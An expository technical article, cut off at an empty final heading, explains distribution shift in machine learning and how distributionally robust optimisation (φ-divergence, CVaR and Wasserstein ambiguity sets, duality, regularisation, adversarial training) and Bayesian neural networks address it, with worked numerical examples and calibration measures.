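# Distributionally robust optimisation and Bayesian neural networks under distribution shift

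## Why a model that tests well can fail in use

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) are two ways of building a machine-learning model that has to work on data unlike its training data. The developer using DRO first chooses a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, then trains the model to keep its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, low on the least favourable distribution in that set. This usually lowers average performance but limits how badly the model does anywhere in the set. A BNN keeps many settings of a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of one. It averages their predictions according to each setting's posterior probability, which is how probable the setting is given the training data. Where the settings disagree, the averaged prediction becomes less confident, and a user can read the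 disagreement as a sign that the prediction is uncertain.

Both methods respond to a weakness in standard training, which works well under a condition that deployed models often violate.

### What standard training assumes

A supervised model is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a prediction of a label y, such as an animal's name or a diagnosis. Developers would like to minimise the model's risk, which is its expected loss over the whole distribution that the data come from. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows that distribution. So developers minimise the average loss on the n training examples they have:

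R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and the strategy of minimising it empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes ERM as a practical strategy, used in the hope of approximately minimising the true risk. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that this depends on the training examples and the later data being independent draws from the same distribution. The empirical risk then converges to the true risk as the number of examples grows, and a model that minimises the empirical risk comes close to minimising the true risk.

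The usual test of a model does not check how it performs on data that differ from its training data. Developers set aside part of their data, train on the rest and score the model on the part they set aside. Both parts come from the same collection, so the score estimates the loss on more data of the same kind. A tumour detector can score very well on held-out slides from the hospitals that supplied the training slides, and that score may be correct, but it does not measure how the detector will do at another hospital.

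Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one that produces the data the model is used on. It can begin before deployment. In an example from Tamang and colleagues, someone assembles a set of handwritten characters and discards the illegible ones. Some characters are more likely than others to be illegible, so the remaining set no longer contains characters in the same proportions as real handwriting.

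### How the data can change

The distribution of the data is the product of two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y|x) is how the label depends on the input.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the distribution of labels given inputs, P(y|x), stays the same. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a study of reliability in large pretrained models, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs that then receives a drawing of a dog. The correct label is still "dog", but the drawing looks unlike anything in the training set.

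Subpopulation shift leaves every group's own data as they were and changes the groups' shares. If the training distribution is a mixture Σ q_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution of group g and q_g its share, only the q_g move. A classifier that learned from dogs of all breeds and then meets only terriers is in this position. The consequences can be large even though the model has seen every group. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, report a model that identifies land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Both regions were in the training data. (The test images also came from later years, so passing time accounts for some of the errors too.)

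Third, the label rule P(y|x) itself can change, which researchers often call concept shift. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from past usage times, temperature and humidity, but fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. A street with new solar panels draws less from the grid at noon than it used to in the same weather, so the old prediction for the same inputs is now too high.

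Finally, the input may have no right answer among those the model can give, like a fox shown to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog". The model should flag such an input, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Tamang and colleagues group this case with a changed label rule under "semantic shift", although a changed rule gives old inputs new labels and so calls for retraining the model rather than having it refuse to answer.

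Real shifts rarely come in pure form. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 prediction tasks from sources such as health records, surveys and credit files, and they hold that nearly every real shift is an unknown mixture of changes in the inputs, in the labels and in the relation between them. They measured how much accuracy a well-tuned standard model lost on each task:

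- 34.5 percentage points when predicting whether pupils answer the next question correctly, after a move to other schools;
- 22.6 points for repayment of home-equity credit, across levels of estimated credit risk;
- 5.9 points for hospital readmission of diabetic patients, across sources of admission;
- 1.3 points for income, across regions of the United States.

These numbers show how much damage a shift can do, but not how often it does so, because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant drop, and Koh and colleagues likewise left out datasets whose shifts had little effect. The ordinary test is still useful, since accuracy without shift and accuracy under shift rose together over the 15 tasks and 19 kinds of model, with a correlation of 0.81. However, a good test score overstates the level of performance to expect under shift.

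### How an average hides a group

An example shows why ERM is vulnerable to subpopulation shift in particular. Suppose 90% of the data comes from group A and 10% from group B, and a developer has two candidate models.

| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss (90% A, 10% B) | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Under ERM the developer picks model 1, since 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18 is less than 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.21. A developer who compares the models on their worst group picks model 2, since 0.30 is less than 0.90.

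Let b be group B's share of the people who use the deployed system. Model 1 has an average loss of 0.10 + 0.80b and model 2 has 0.20 + 0.10b, so the two are equal when b is one seventh, or about 14%. A rise in B's share from 10% to 15% is therefore enough to make model 1, the ERM choice, worse than model 2, and when the groups are the same size its loss is twice as high (0.50 against 0.25). Model 2, the worst-case choice, does worse when B's share is small. Its average loss is 0.03 higher than model 1's if the share stays at 10%, and twice as high if group B disappears.

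The developer does not have to guess b to apply the worst-case rule. The loss on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when the mixture contains only that group. Minimising the loss on the worst possible mixture is therefore the same as minimising the loss on the worst group, and *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bases its account of subpopulation shift on this equivalence.

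Yang and colleagues also found something close to the two-model example in real training runs. A network changes throughout training, and someone has to choose which version to keep. On six datasets, they compared rules for making that choice with an ideal rule that always kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy. When they kept the version with the highest overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 15.0 points below the ideal on average, and 30.9 points below it on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. When they kept the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class, the average gap was only 1.8 points, and this rule needs no information about groups. The two rules did about equally well on one of the six datasets, pictures of cats and dogs, so the harm from choosing by overall accuracy evidently depends on the data.

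### Staying accurate and signalling doubt

In the example, model 2 limits the loss on group B, but the table does not show whether either model becomes less confident when it is likely to be wrong. People often use the word "robust" without distinguishing between staying accurate after a shift and giving warning when accuracy has been lost. Tran and colleagues treat these as separate requirements, which they call robust generalisation and uncertainty. The second is useful in selective prediction, where a system hands low-confidence cases to a person, which helps only if those cases are the ones the model is likely to get wrong.

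Confidence here means the probability that a classifier assigns to its top answer. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, predictions with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025, *Beyond Overconfidence*).

The most common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

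ECE = Σₛ (|Bₛ| / N) · |acc(Bₛ) − conf(Bₛ)|

For example, a model might make 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are right. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a forecaster can get a perfect ECE by predicting the base rate every time. If it rains on half of all days, a forecast of 50% every morning has an ECE of zero but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. For this reason researchers also report the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened (1 for the actual outcome, 0 for the others), averaged over outcomes and cases. The constant forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.25. Suppose another forecaster predicts 90% on half the days and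 10% on the rest, and rain follows at exactly those rates. Her ECE is also zero, but her Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Her score is 0.16 lower because her forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities, but errors in the probabilities of rare events barely change it.

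Even without any shift, a more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Hekler and colleagues tested image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt had the higher calibration error because its confidence was too low.

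If a model's confidence fell along with its accuracy under shift, its users could see that something had changed. They could even estimate its accuracy from its average confidence without waiting for correct labels, which *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) names as one benefit of calibrated probabilities. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) gives the clearest recent evidence that confidence may not fall as far as accuracy. The study trained networks to recognise broad categories from some subtypes and tested them on others, such as teaching "vehicle" with cars and aeroplanes and then showing a ship. The test pictures were sharp and the broad labels still applied. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on most of the datasets, and by 7 to 13 points on a dataset of plant and animal species, while confidence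 fell by only 2 to 16 points. The accuracy of one ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 91.0% to 60.7% while its average confidence fell from 93.4% to 82.3%, so an estimate of accuracy based on confidence would have been more than 20 points too high.

Su and colleagues then tested whether any loss of accuracy produces the same overconfidence. They degraded images of familiar subtypes with noise, blur and similar corruptions until ResNet-50's accuracy had fallen as much as it did on unseen subtypes. Confidence fell by 17.3 points on average for the corrupted images, but by only 9.9 for the unseen subtypes. A drop in confidence is therefore a weaker sign of error when the ship is of an unfamiliar kind than when the image is visibly damaged. The main experiments used networks that had not been pretrained on other data. In a control experiment, pretraining reduced the overconfidence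 but did not remove it.

Temperature scaling needs little computation and can improve a network's calibration on data without shift. The developer divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, this cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But the developer chooses the number using data without shift, and the same method raised the ECE of EVA, another recent network, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of image corruption. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) conclude more generally in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

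Part of the difficulty is that a single probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome, which more data would not reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data would reduce it. Someone who has tossed a fair coin ten thousand times and someone who has just picked up a bent one may both give heads a 50% probability, but only the second has much to learn from further tosses. The distinction depends on the model, as Gillis and Trappenberg stress. For example, variation in patients' recovery appears random under a model that omits their age, but adding age makes some of it predictable.

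Distribution shift mainly creates epistemic uncertainty, because the training data do not determine what to predict for inputs they did not cover. DRO is mainly a way to keep the model accurate. It lowers the loss on the distributions in its ambiguity set but does not signal when the data leave that set. BNNs mainly help by warning the user. Predictions from their different weight settings should disagree most where the training data are least informative, so the user can tell which predictions to distrust even if the network makes no fewer mistakes.

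## How distributionally robust optimisation works

In symbols, the DRO problem for an ambiguity set 𝒰 is

min_f sup_{Q ∈ 𝒰} E_Q[L(f(x), y)]

E_Q means the expected value when the data follow distribution Q. The supremum, sup, is the highest expected loss over the distributions in 𝒰, or the value that the losses approach if none reaches it. One can read the formula as a game in which the developer picks a model f, and an imaginary adversary who knows f then picks the distribution in 𝒰 on which f has the highest expected loss. The developer wants the model with the lowest worst-case loss.

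How cautious the model becomes depends on 𝒰. If 𝒰 contains only the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n training examples a probability of 1/n, the adversary has no choice and DRO is the same as ERM. If 𝒰 contains every distribution on the possible data, the adversary puts all the probability on the most harmful data point, and the developer prepares only for that point. This older approach is called robust optimisation, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the field, warns that it can be too conservative for practical use. DRO uses sets between these extremes.

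### Origins and moment sets

The survey traces DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who has to order papers before knowing the demand for them. Scarf assumed the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that does best under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance.

Economists later developed a theory of this kind of pessimism. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 blue balls and the other with red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains this, since an estimate that makes red less likely than a half makes blue more likely than a half. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people may consider a set of probability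 distributions and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. DRO applies the same rule with loss in place of utility. The theory does not specify which distributions a developer should put in the set.

Scarf's set is a moment set. If ξ is the data vector, μ its mean and M its matrix of second moments, the set is

𝒰 = {Q : E_Q[ξ] = μ, E_Q[ξξᵀ] = M}

Fixing μ and M fixes the mean and the covariance. The set contains every distribution with that mean and covariance, including some with very odd shapes, but it excludes any shift that moves the mean. A normally distributed quantity lies at least two standard deviations from its mean with probability of about 4.6%. Over the moment set, this probability can be as high as 25%. The distribution that reaches 25% puts 75% of the probability on the mean and 12.5% on each of the points two standard deviations away.

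More data do not remove this three-point distribution from the set, even if a million observations look normal. For Scarf's newsvendor, the worst demand distribution has only two possible values. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) cite an earlier result that the order based on this distribution performs poorly under more likely patterns of demand. In 2010, Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye allowed for errors in the estimated moments by letting the moments vary within bounds, but this enlarges the set without removing the odd distributions.

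In the 2010s researchers turned to sets of all distributions within some radius ρ of a reference distribution P̂, usually the empirical one. The developer can shrink such a set towards P̂ as data accumulate. The set's contents depend on the measure of distance, and the two common choices are φ-divergences and the Wasserstein distance.

### Sets that reweight the data

Let pᵢ be the probability of example i under the reference distribution and qᵢ its probability under Q. A φ-divergence is

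D_φ(Q, P̂) = Σ pᵢ φ(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The ambiguity set contains every Q with D_φ(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ. Three choices of φ are common:

- φ(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ);
- φ(s) = (s − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence;
- φ(s) = ½|s − 1| gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event.

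An adversary with a KL or χ² budget can make some training examples count for more and others for less. The set therefore contains subpopulation shifts up to a certain size, including shifts between groups that nobody has labelled. It also contains covariate shifts towards inputs that were rare in training. It does not contain inputs that were absent, because an example with zero probability under P̂ keeps zero probability. If the training set has only photographs of dogs, no KL radius protects against drawings of dogs. (A total variation set can include a small probability of unseen data, but most researchers exclude that by definition.)

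Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, conclude that if the true distribution is continuous, a KL set around the empirical distribution excludes it, whatever the radius. This is because every distribution in the set puts positive probability on individual training points, while a continuous distribution gives each single point zero probability.

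### How duality makes the problem small

Even a set of reweightings contains infinitely many distributions, and with a million training examples the adversary has a million weights to choose. Duality replaces that choice with a search over one or two numbers. The derivation for the KL case takes only a few lines. In it, ℓ is the loss of a fixed model on an example.

The first step is to replace the limit on divergence with a penalty. The adversary may now choose any Q, but its score is E_Q[ℓ] − λ(KL(Q, P̂) − ρ), where λ ≥ 0. This subtracts λ from the expected loss for each unit of KL divergence above ρ and adds λ for each unit below it. For any Q inside the set, the divergence is at most ρ, so the score is at least E_Q[ℓ]. The adversary's best score is therefore at least as high as the worst-case loss for any λ ≥ 0.

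Next, find her best choice at a given price. Let Q_λ be the distribution that multiplies each example's weight by exp(ℓ/λ) and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms of those weights and substituting gives, for every Q,

E_Q[ℓ] − λ KL(Q, P̂) = λ log E_P̂[exp(ℓ/λ)] − λ KL(Q, Q_λ)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when its two arguments are the same. The right-hand side is therefore highest at Q = Q_λ, where it equals λ log E_P̂[exp(ℓ/λ)].

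Every price λ thus gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the lowest bound is the most useful. At the price where Q_λ lies exactly ρ away from P̂, the adversary could have chosen Q_λ under the original limit as well, so the bound is exact:

sup E_Q[ℓ] = inf_{λ>0} { λρ + λ log E_P̂[exp(ℓ/λ)] }

If ρ is so large that no positive λ has this property, the best λ is zero and the worst-case loss is the highest loss in the data.

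Suppose a classifier has 10% error, and let ℓ be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The adversary can raise the error to 20% by doubling the weight of every error and multiplying the weight of every correct answer by 8/9. The KL divergence of this reweighting is 0.2 log 2 + 0.8 log(8/9) = 0.0444 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Suppose the developer sets ρ to this value. The table shows the bound for several values of the Lagrange multiplier on the KL constraint.

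| λ | λρ | λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)] | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.022 | 0.247 | 0.269 |
| 1.00 | 0.044 | 0.159 | 0.203 |
| 1.23 | 0.055 | 0.145 | 0.200 |
| 2.00 | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.215 |

The bound is lowest at λ ≈ 1.23, where it equals 20%. Q_λ multiplies the odds of an error by exp(1/λ). Raising the error from 10% to 20% raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so λ = 1/log 2.25 ≈ 1.23. At first, the radius grows proportionally faster than the increase in error. An error of 15% requires a radius of 0.0122 nats, 20% requires 0.0444 and 30% requires 0.154. At 2.30 nats, the adversary can put all the weight on errors.

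The example also shows a limit of these sets. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that the worst-case loss over a divergence set depends only on how the losses are distributed. When every loss is 0 or 1, the error rate determines that distribution, so the model with the lowest error also has the lowest worst-case error. DRO and ERM can select different models when losses vary in size. The logarithmic loss, for example, grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label.

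Other φ-divergences need two numbers instead of one. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) gives the general formula

sup E_Q[ℓ] = inf_{λ≥0, η} { λ E_P̂[φ*((ℓ − η)/λ)] + λρ + η }

where φ*(s) is the largest value of st − φ(t) over all t. For the KL divergence, φ*(s) = exp(s) − 1. The best η is then λ log E_P̂[exp(ℓ/λ)], and substituting it gives back the earlier formula. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) derives the KL case in this way, and assumes that E[exp(tℓ)] is finite for every t. This always holds for a finite set of examples with finite losses, but it can fail if the developer uses a reference distribution with a heavy tail of large losses.

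*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler description for a small radius: the worst-case loss over a KL set is approximately the average loss plus √(2ρ · Var(ℓ)), where Var(ℓ) is the variance of the losses. In the example the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the approximation gives 0.10 + √(2 × 0.0444 × 0.09) = 0.189, close to the exact 0.200. This form of DRO therefore penalises models whose losses are uneven. In training, the developer can compute the current losses, find the adversary's weights, take a step that reduces the weighted average loss, and repeat. AdaBoost, an algorithm that keeps raising the weights of misclassified examples, is a special case.

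### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction α of losses. It is also the worst-case expected loss when an adversary can reweight the data but can give no example more than 1/α times its original weight. She gives the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until the weights sum to one, which happens when she has covered a fraction α of the data. The expected loss is then the mean loss over that fraction.

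This set also has the form of a φ-divergence set, with φ equal to zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond it. The general formula then reduces to a search over one number:

CVaR_α(ℓ) = inf_η { η + E_P̂[max(ℓ − η, 0)]/α }

The best η is the cut-off above which a loss belongs to the worst fraction. For the classifier with 10% error, α = 0.5 gives a CVaR of 20%, because the worst half of the data contains all the errors.

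CVaR protects groups without anyone having to identify them. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the training data, then a distribution consisting only of that group gives no example more than 1/α times its original weight. That distribution is therefore in the set, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the CVaR. In the earlier example, group B makes up 10% of the data. Model 1 has a loss of 0.10 on group A and 0.90 on group B, and model 2 has losses of 0.20 and 0.30. If every member of a group has the same loss, CVaR with α = 0.2 is 0.50 for model 1 and 0.25 for model 2. The developer would choose model 2 for any α below 0.7. At α = 0.7, the adversary can raise B's share to 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, where the two models have the same average loss.

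In real data, losses vary within a group, so the worst 10% of examples will not coincide with group B, and the CVaR will usually be higher than the loss of any group of that size. Group DRO is less conservative because it considers only mixtures of predefined groups, but it needs group labels.

More generally, Kuhn and colleagues report that, under a mild continuity condition, every coherent risk measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of distributions. In financial mathematics, a risk measure is coherent if it satisfies a few axioms, one of which is that the risk of two combined positions never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. With a total variation set of radius r, the adversary moves a share r of the probability from the lowest losses to the highest, so the worst-case expected loss combines a CVaR with the maximum loss.

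All these sets give the adversary a reason to put more weight on high losses. This is harmful when some labels are wrong, because mislabelled examples often have high losses and DRO then trains the model harder to reproduce the mistakes. Robust statistics instead reduces the influence of outliers. Blanchet and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. Robust statistics deals with data corrupted before training, so the statistician can look for a favourable corrected version. DRO prepares for the worst case because the change comes after training, when the developer can no longer respond.

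### Sets that move the data

A Wasserstein set lets the adversary change the examples themselves. Imagine the probability under P̂ as piles of sand, one at each training point. To turn P̂ into Q, someone has to move sand, and the cost of moving it is the amount times the distance. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(Q, P̂) = inf_γ E_γ[d(ξ, ξ′)]

Here d is a distance between data points, and γ ranges over all joint distributions of ξ and ξ′ in which ξ follows Q and ξ′ follows P̂. Each γ specifies how much probability moves from each point to each other point. The ambiguity set contains every Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ.

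A radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move every example by 0.1, or 1% of the probability by 10. The set therefore contains covariate shifts to inputs that never occurred in training, such as those from a slightly noisier camera. It also contains reweightings, but how much of the radius they use depends on how far apart the examples are. Moving 10% of the probability from group A to group B uses 0.1 times the distance between them, so a set that covers sensor noise may exclude a modest change in the groups' shares. Whether the labels can change depends on d, which can assign a small, large or infinite distance to a change of label. Unlike a KL set, a Wasserstein set around the data can contain a continuous true distribution, and with a suitable radius it does so with a stated probability.

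Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the difference between KL and Wasserstein sets with an image recorded by a device with poor contrast. The data are the counts of pixels at each of 256 grey levels. The true image has a KL divergence of 5.05 from the recorded one, while an image far too dark to show many details has a divergence of only 2.33. Any KL set large enough to contain the true image must also contain the dark one. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so a Wasserstein set with a radius between these values contains the true image and excludes the dark one. KL divergence compares the counts at each grey level separately, so it doesn't reflect that level 100 is close to level 101.

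This advantage depends on having a meaningful distance. Grey levels have one, but the pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs can be large even when one just shows the same dog slightly further to the left.

The right set also depends on what is wrong with the data. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, suggest a total variation set for samples with outliers, with a radius equal to the fraction of outliers. For measurement noise with a known bound, they suggest a Wasserstein set of order ∞, which limits how far any probability may move. For samples from a shifted population, they suggest order 2, which limits the root mean squared distance. A developer with several data sources can build a set around each and keep only the distributions in all of them. The smaller set gives less conservative decisions but makes the calculation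 much harder. For Wasserstein sets, known exact methods go through every combination of one data point from each source, so three sources with 1,000 points each produce a billion combinations. Şen and colleagues avoid this with an approximation that bounds the worst-case loss from above.

For a single Wasserstein set, duality again reduces the problem. With λ now a price per unit of distance, Gao and Kleywegt prove under weak conditions that

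sup E_Q[ℓ] = min_{λ≥0} { λρ + (1/n) Σ sup_ξ [ℓ(ξ) − λ d(ξ, ξᵢ)] }

For each training point ξᵢ, the adversary looks for the position ξ where the increase in loss most exceeds the penalty for moving the point there. When a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that moves each training point to a single new position, except for at most one point whose probability it splits between two. The adversary therefore needs at most n + 1 positions, but finding them can still be hard. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that the calculation becomes a finite convex problem, which standard software solves reliably, if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data. A neural network's loss generally does not have this form.

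### Why regularisation is a form of DRO

For linear models, the Wasserstein problem reduces to something developers already do. A linear classifier predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the weighted sum of the inputs. Its loss depends on the margin y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the prediction is right. Suppose the loss changes by at most one unit for each unit of margin, as is true of the logistic loss and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin).

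If the adversary moves an input by a vector Δ, the margin changes by at most ‖w‖_* · ‖Δ‖. The dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest change in ⟨w, x⟩ that a movement of length one can produce. Since the average movement cannot exceed ρ, the average loss can't rise by more than ρ‖w‖_*. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove that the adversary can come as close to this limit as she likes, so that

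worst-case loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩) + ρ‖w‖_*

The right-hand side is the average loss plus a penalty on large weights. Statisticians have long used such penalties, called regularisation, to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in a small training set. The choice of distance determines the form of the penalty. If the distance is Euclidean, the penalty is the Euclidean length of w. If the distance is the largest change to any single input, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso, a popular method that sets many weights to zero. For w = (3, 4), an average loss of 0.20 and a radius of 0.05, the worst-case loss is 0.20 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.45 in the first case and 0.20 + 0.05 × 7 = 0.55 in the second.

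The equality holds under four conditions:

- the model is linear;
- the loss is a convex function of the margin with a limited slope (if the steepest slope is not one, it multiplies the penalty);
- the inputs can take any value;
- the adversary cannot change labels.

The third condition matters because the adversary can reach the limit by moving a tiny part of one example's probability an enormous distance in the direction that lowers the margin. Real images cannot change that much, since pixel intensities have a maximum. When the inputs have bounds, the formula still gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss, but the true value may be lower. The fourth condition means that ordinary regularisation treats every training label as correct. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider this assumption untenable in most applications, and also solve the problem for an adversary who can change labels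 at a finite cost.

Squared error in regression has no limit on its slope, so it needs a different measure of how far the adversary moves the data. Blanchet and colleagues report that if this measure is the squared distance and the adversary cannot change labels, the worst-case loss is (√(mean squared error) + √ρ · ‖w‖_*)². When the distance is the largest change to any single input, minimising this expression gives the square-root lasso, an established method.

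These results show that the strength of the penalty equals the average distance that the data may move. A developer who trains a linear classifier with such a penalty is therefore already solving the Wasserstein DRO problem, and would gain no further robustness by switching to Wasserstein DRO.

### The link to adversarial training

Neural networks can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training is a common defence. At each step, the developer searches for a small change to each training input that raises the loss, then trains the network on the changed inputs. In the standard version, no input may move further than a fixed limit, which corresponds to a Wasserstein set of order ∞. The set in the previous formulas limits only the average movement, so the adversary can concentrate the movement on the inputs where it raises the loss most.

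If a linear classifier with ‖w‖_* = 1 has margins of 3 and 0.5 on two training inputs, its hinge losses are 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. If each input may move by at most 0.4, the margins fall to 2.6 and 0.1, the losses become 0 and 0.9, and the average rises to 0.45. If only the average movement must stay within 0.4, the adversary can move just the second input, by 0.8. Its margin falls to −0.3, its loss rises to 1.3, and the average becomes 0.65. This equals 0.25 + 0.4 × 1, the value from the regularisation formula. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that moving whole training inputs in this way never raises the average loss above the formula's value. The average can reach that value when at least one input lies where the loss has its steepest slope, as the second input does here.

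For a neural network, the most harmful direction differs from one input to the next. Blanchet and colleagues show that, for a small radius and Euclidean distance, the adversary moves each input along the gradient of the loss with respect to that input, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Other distances can give different directions. Worst-case training therefore approximately penalises the size of these gradients, which favours networks whose loss changes little when the input changes. The fast gradient sign method, a simple way to produce adversarial examples, takes one step of this kind and changes every pixel by the same amount.

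For a larger radius, the developer can fix the penalty λ in the dual formula and search for each example's worst position with repeated gradient steps. With a neural network, this search may stop at a harmful position and miss the worst one. The developer then computes a loss lower than the true worst-case loss for that λ, and a network that withstands the changes found in training may still fail on others of the same size.

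## What a worst-case guarantee covers

A developer who trains a model with DRO obtains a number, the worst-case loss over the ambiguity set, and would like to promise that the loss in deployment will not exceed it. Let P be the distribution behind the training data, P̂ the empirical distribution of the sample, and Q the distribution in deployment. The promise rests on three premises:

1. Q lies in the ambiguity set, which here means within a chosen radius of P.
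2. The worst-case loss around the sample P̂ is at least as high as the worst-case loss around P.
3. The optimiser has found a good model and has correctly computed that model's worst-case loss.

If all three hold, the expected loss under Q is at most the certified value. This bounds only the average loss, so individual predictions can still be badly wrong.

### Two uses of the radius

Researchers use the radius, often with the same formulas, to cover both the gap between a finite sample and P and the gap between P and Q that arises when conditions change. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, note that earlier work on φ-divergence sets shrank the radius in proportion to 1/n because it addressed only sampling error. They keep the radius fixed because they want to cover a real change between training and use, which more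 training data would not reduce.

A developer can set the radius for sampling error from the data, for example by cross-validation, which means trying several radii and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out examples. But the held-out examples also come from P, so their loss doesn't measure protection against a shift that has not happened yet. Cross-validation tends to reject a radius large enough to cover such a shift, because the extra caution usually raises the loss on P. Kuhn and colleagues point out that if the radius falls to zero as the sample approaches P, DRO becomes the ordinary problem of minimising the expected loss under P. A developer with ten million examples and a radius set for sampling error may therefore have almost no protection against shift.

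The radius for future shift is an assumption about the world. Slides from one hospital do not reveal how different the next hospital's slides will be. What theory can do is show how much of a given radius remains for shift once sampling error has used its part. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, prove that, with high probability, the worst-case loss computed from the sample with radius ρ is an upper bound on the loss under every Q with

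W₂(P, Q)² ≤ ρ(ρ − ρₙ)

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance of order 2, and ρₙ is the allowance for sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n. If ρₙ is 0.1, a radius of 0.1 covers no shift, a radius of 0.2 covers shifts up to 0.14, and a radius of 0.5 covers shifts up to 0.45.

A φ-divergence set around the sample only reweights the observed examples, so it cannot include new inputs at any radius. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) therefore uses a Wasserstein distance to cover variation missing from the training data.

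When the features are continuous, practically every input in deployment is new, even without a shift. A developer using a φ-divergence therefore has to base the guarantee on the set around P, whose distributions can include unseen inputs that P could have produced. This requires proving that the worst-case loss around the sample is close to the worst-case loss around P, and the guarantee still doesn't cover any kind of input that P never produces.

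### The Wasserstein certificate

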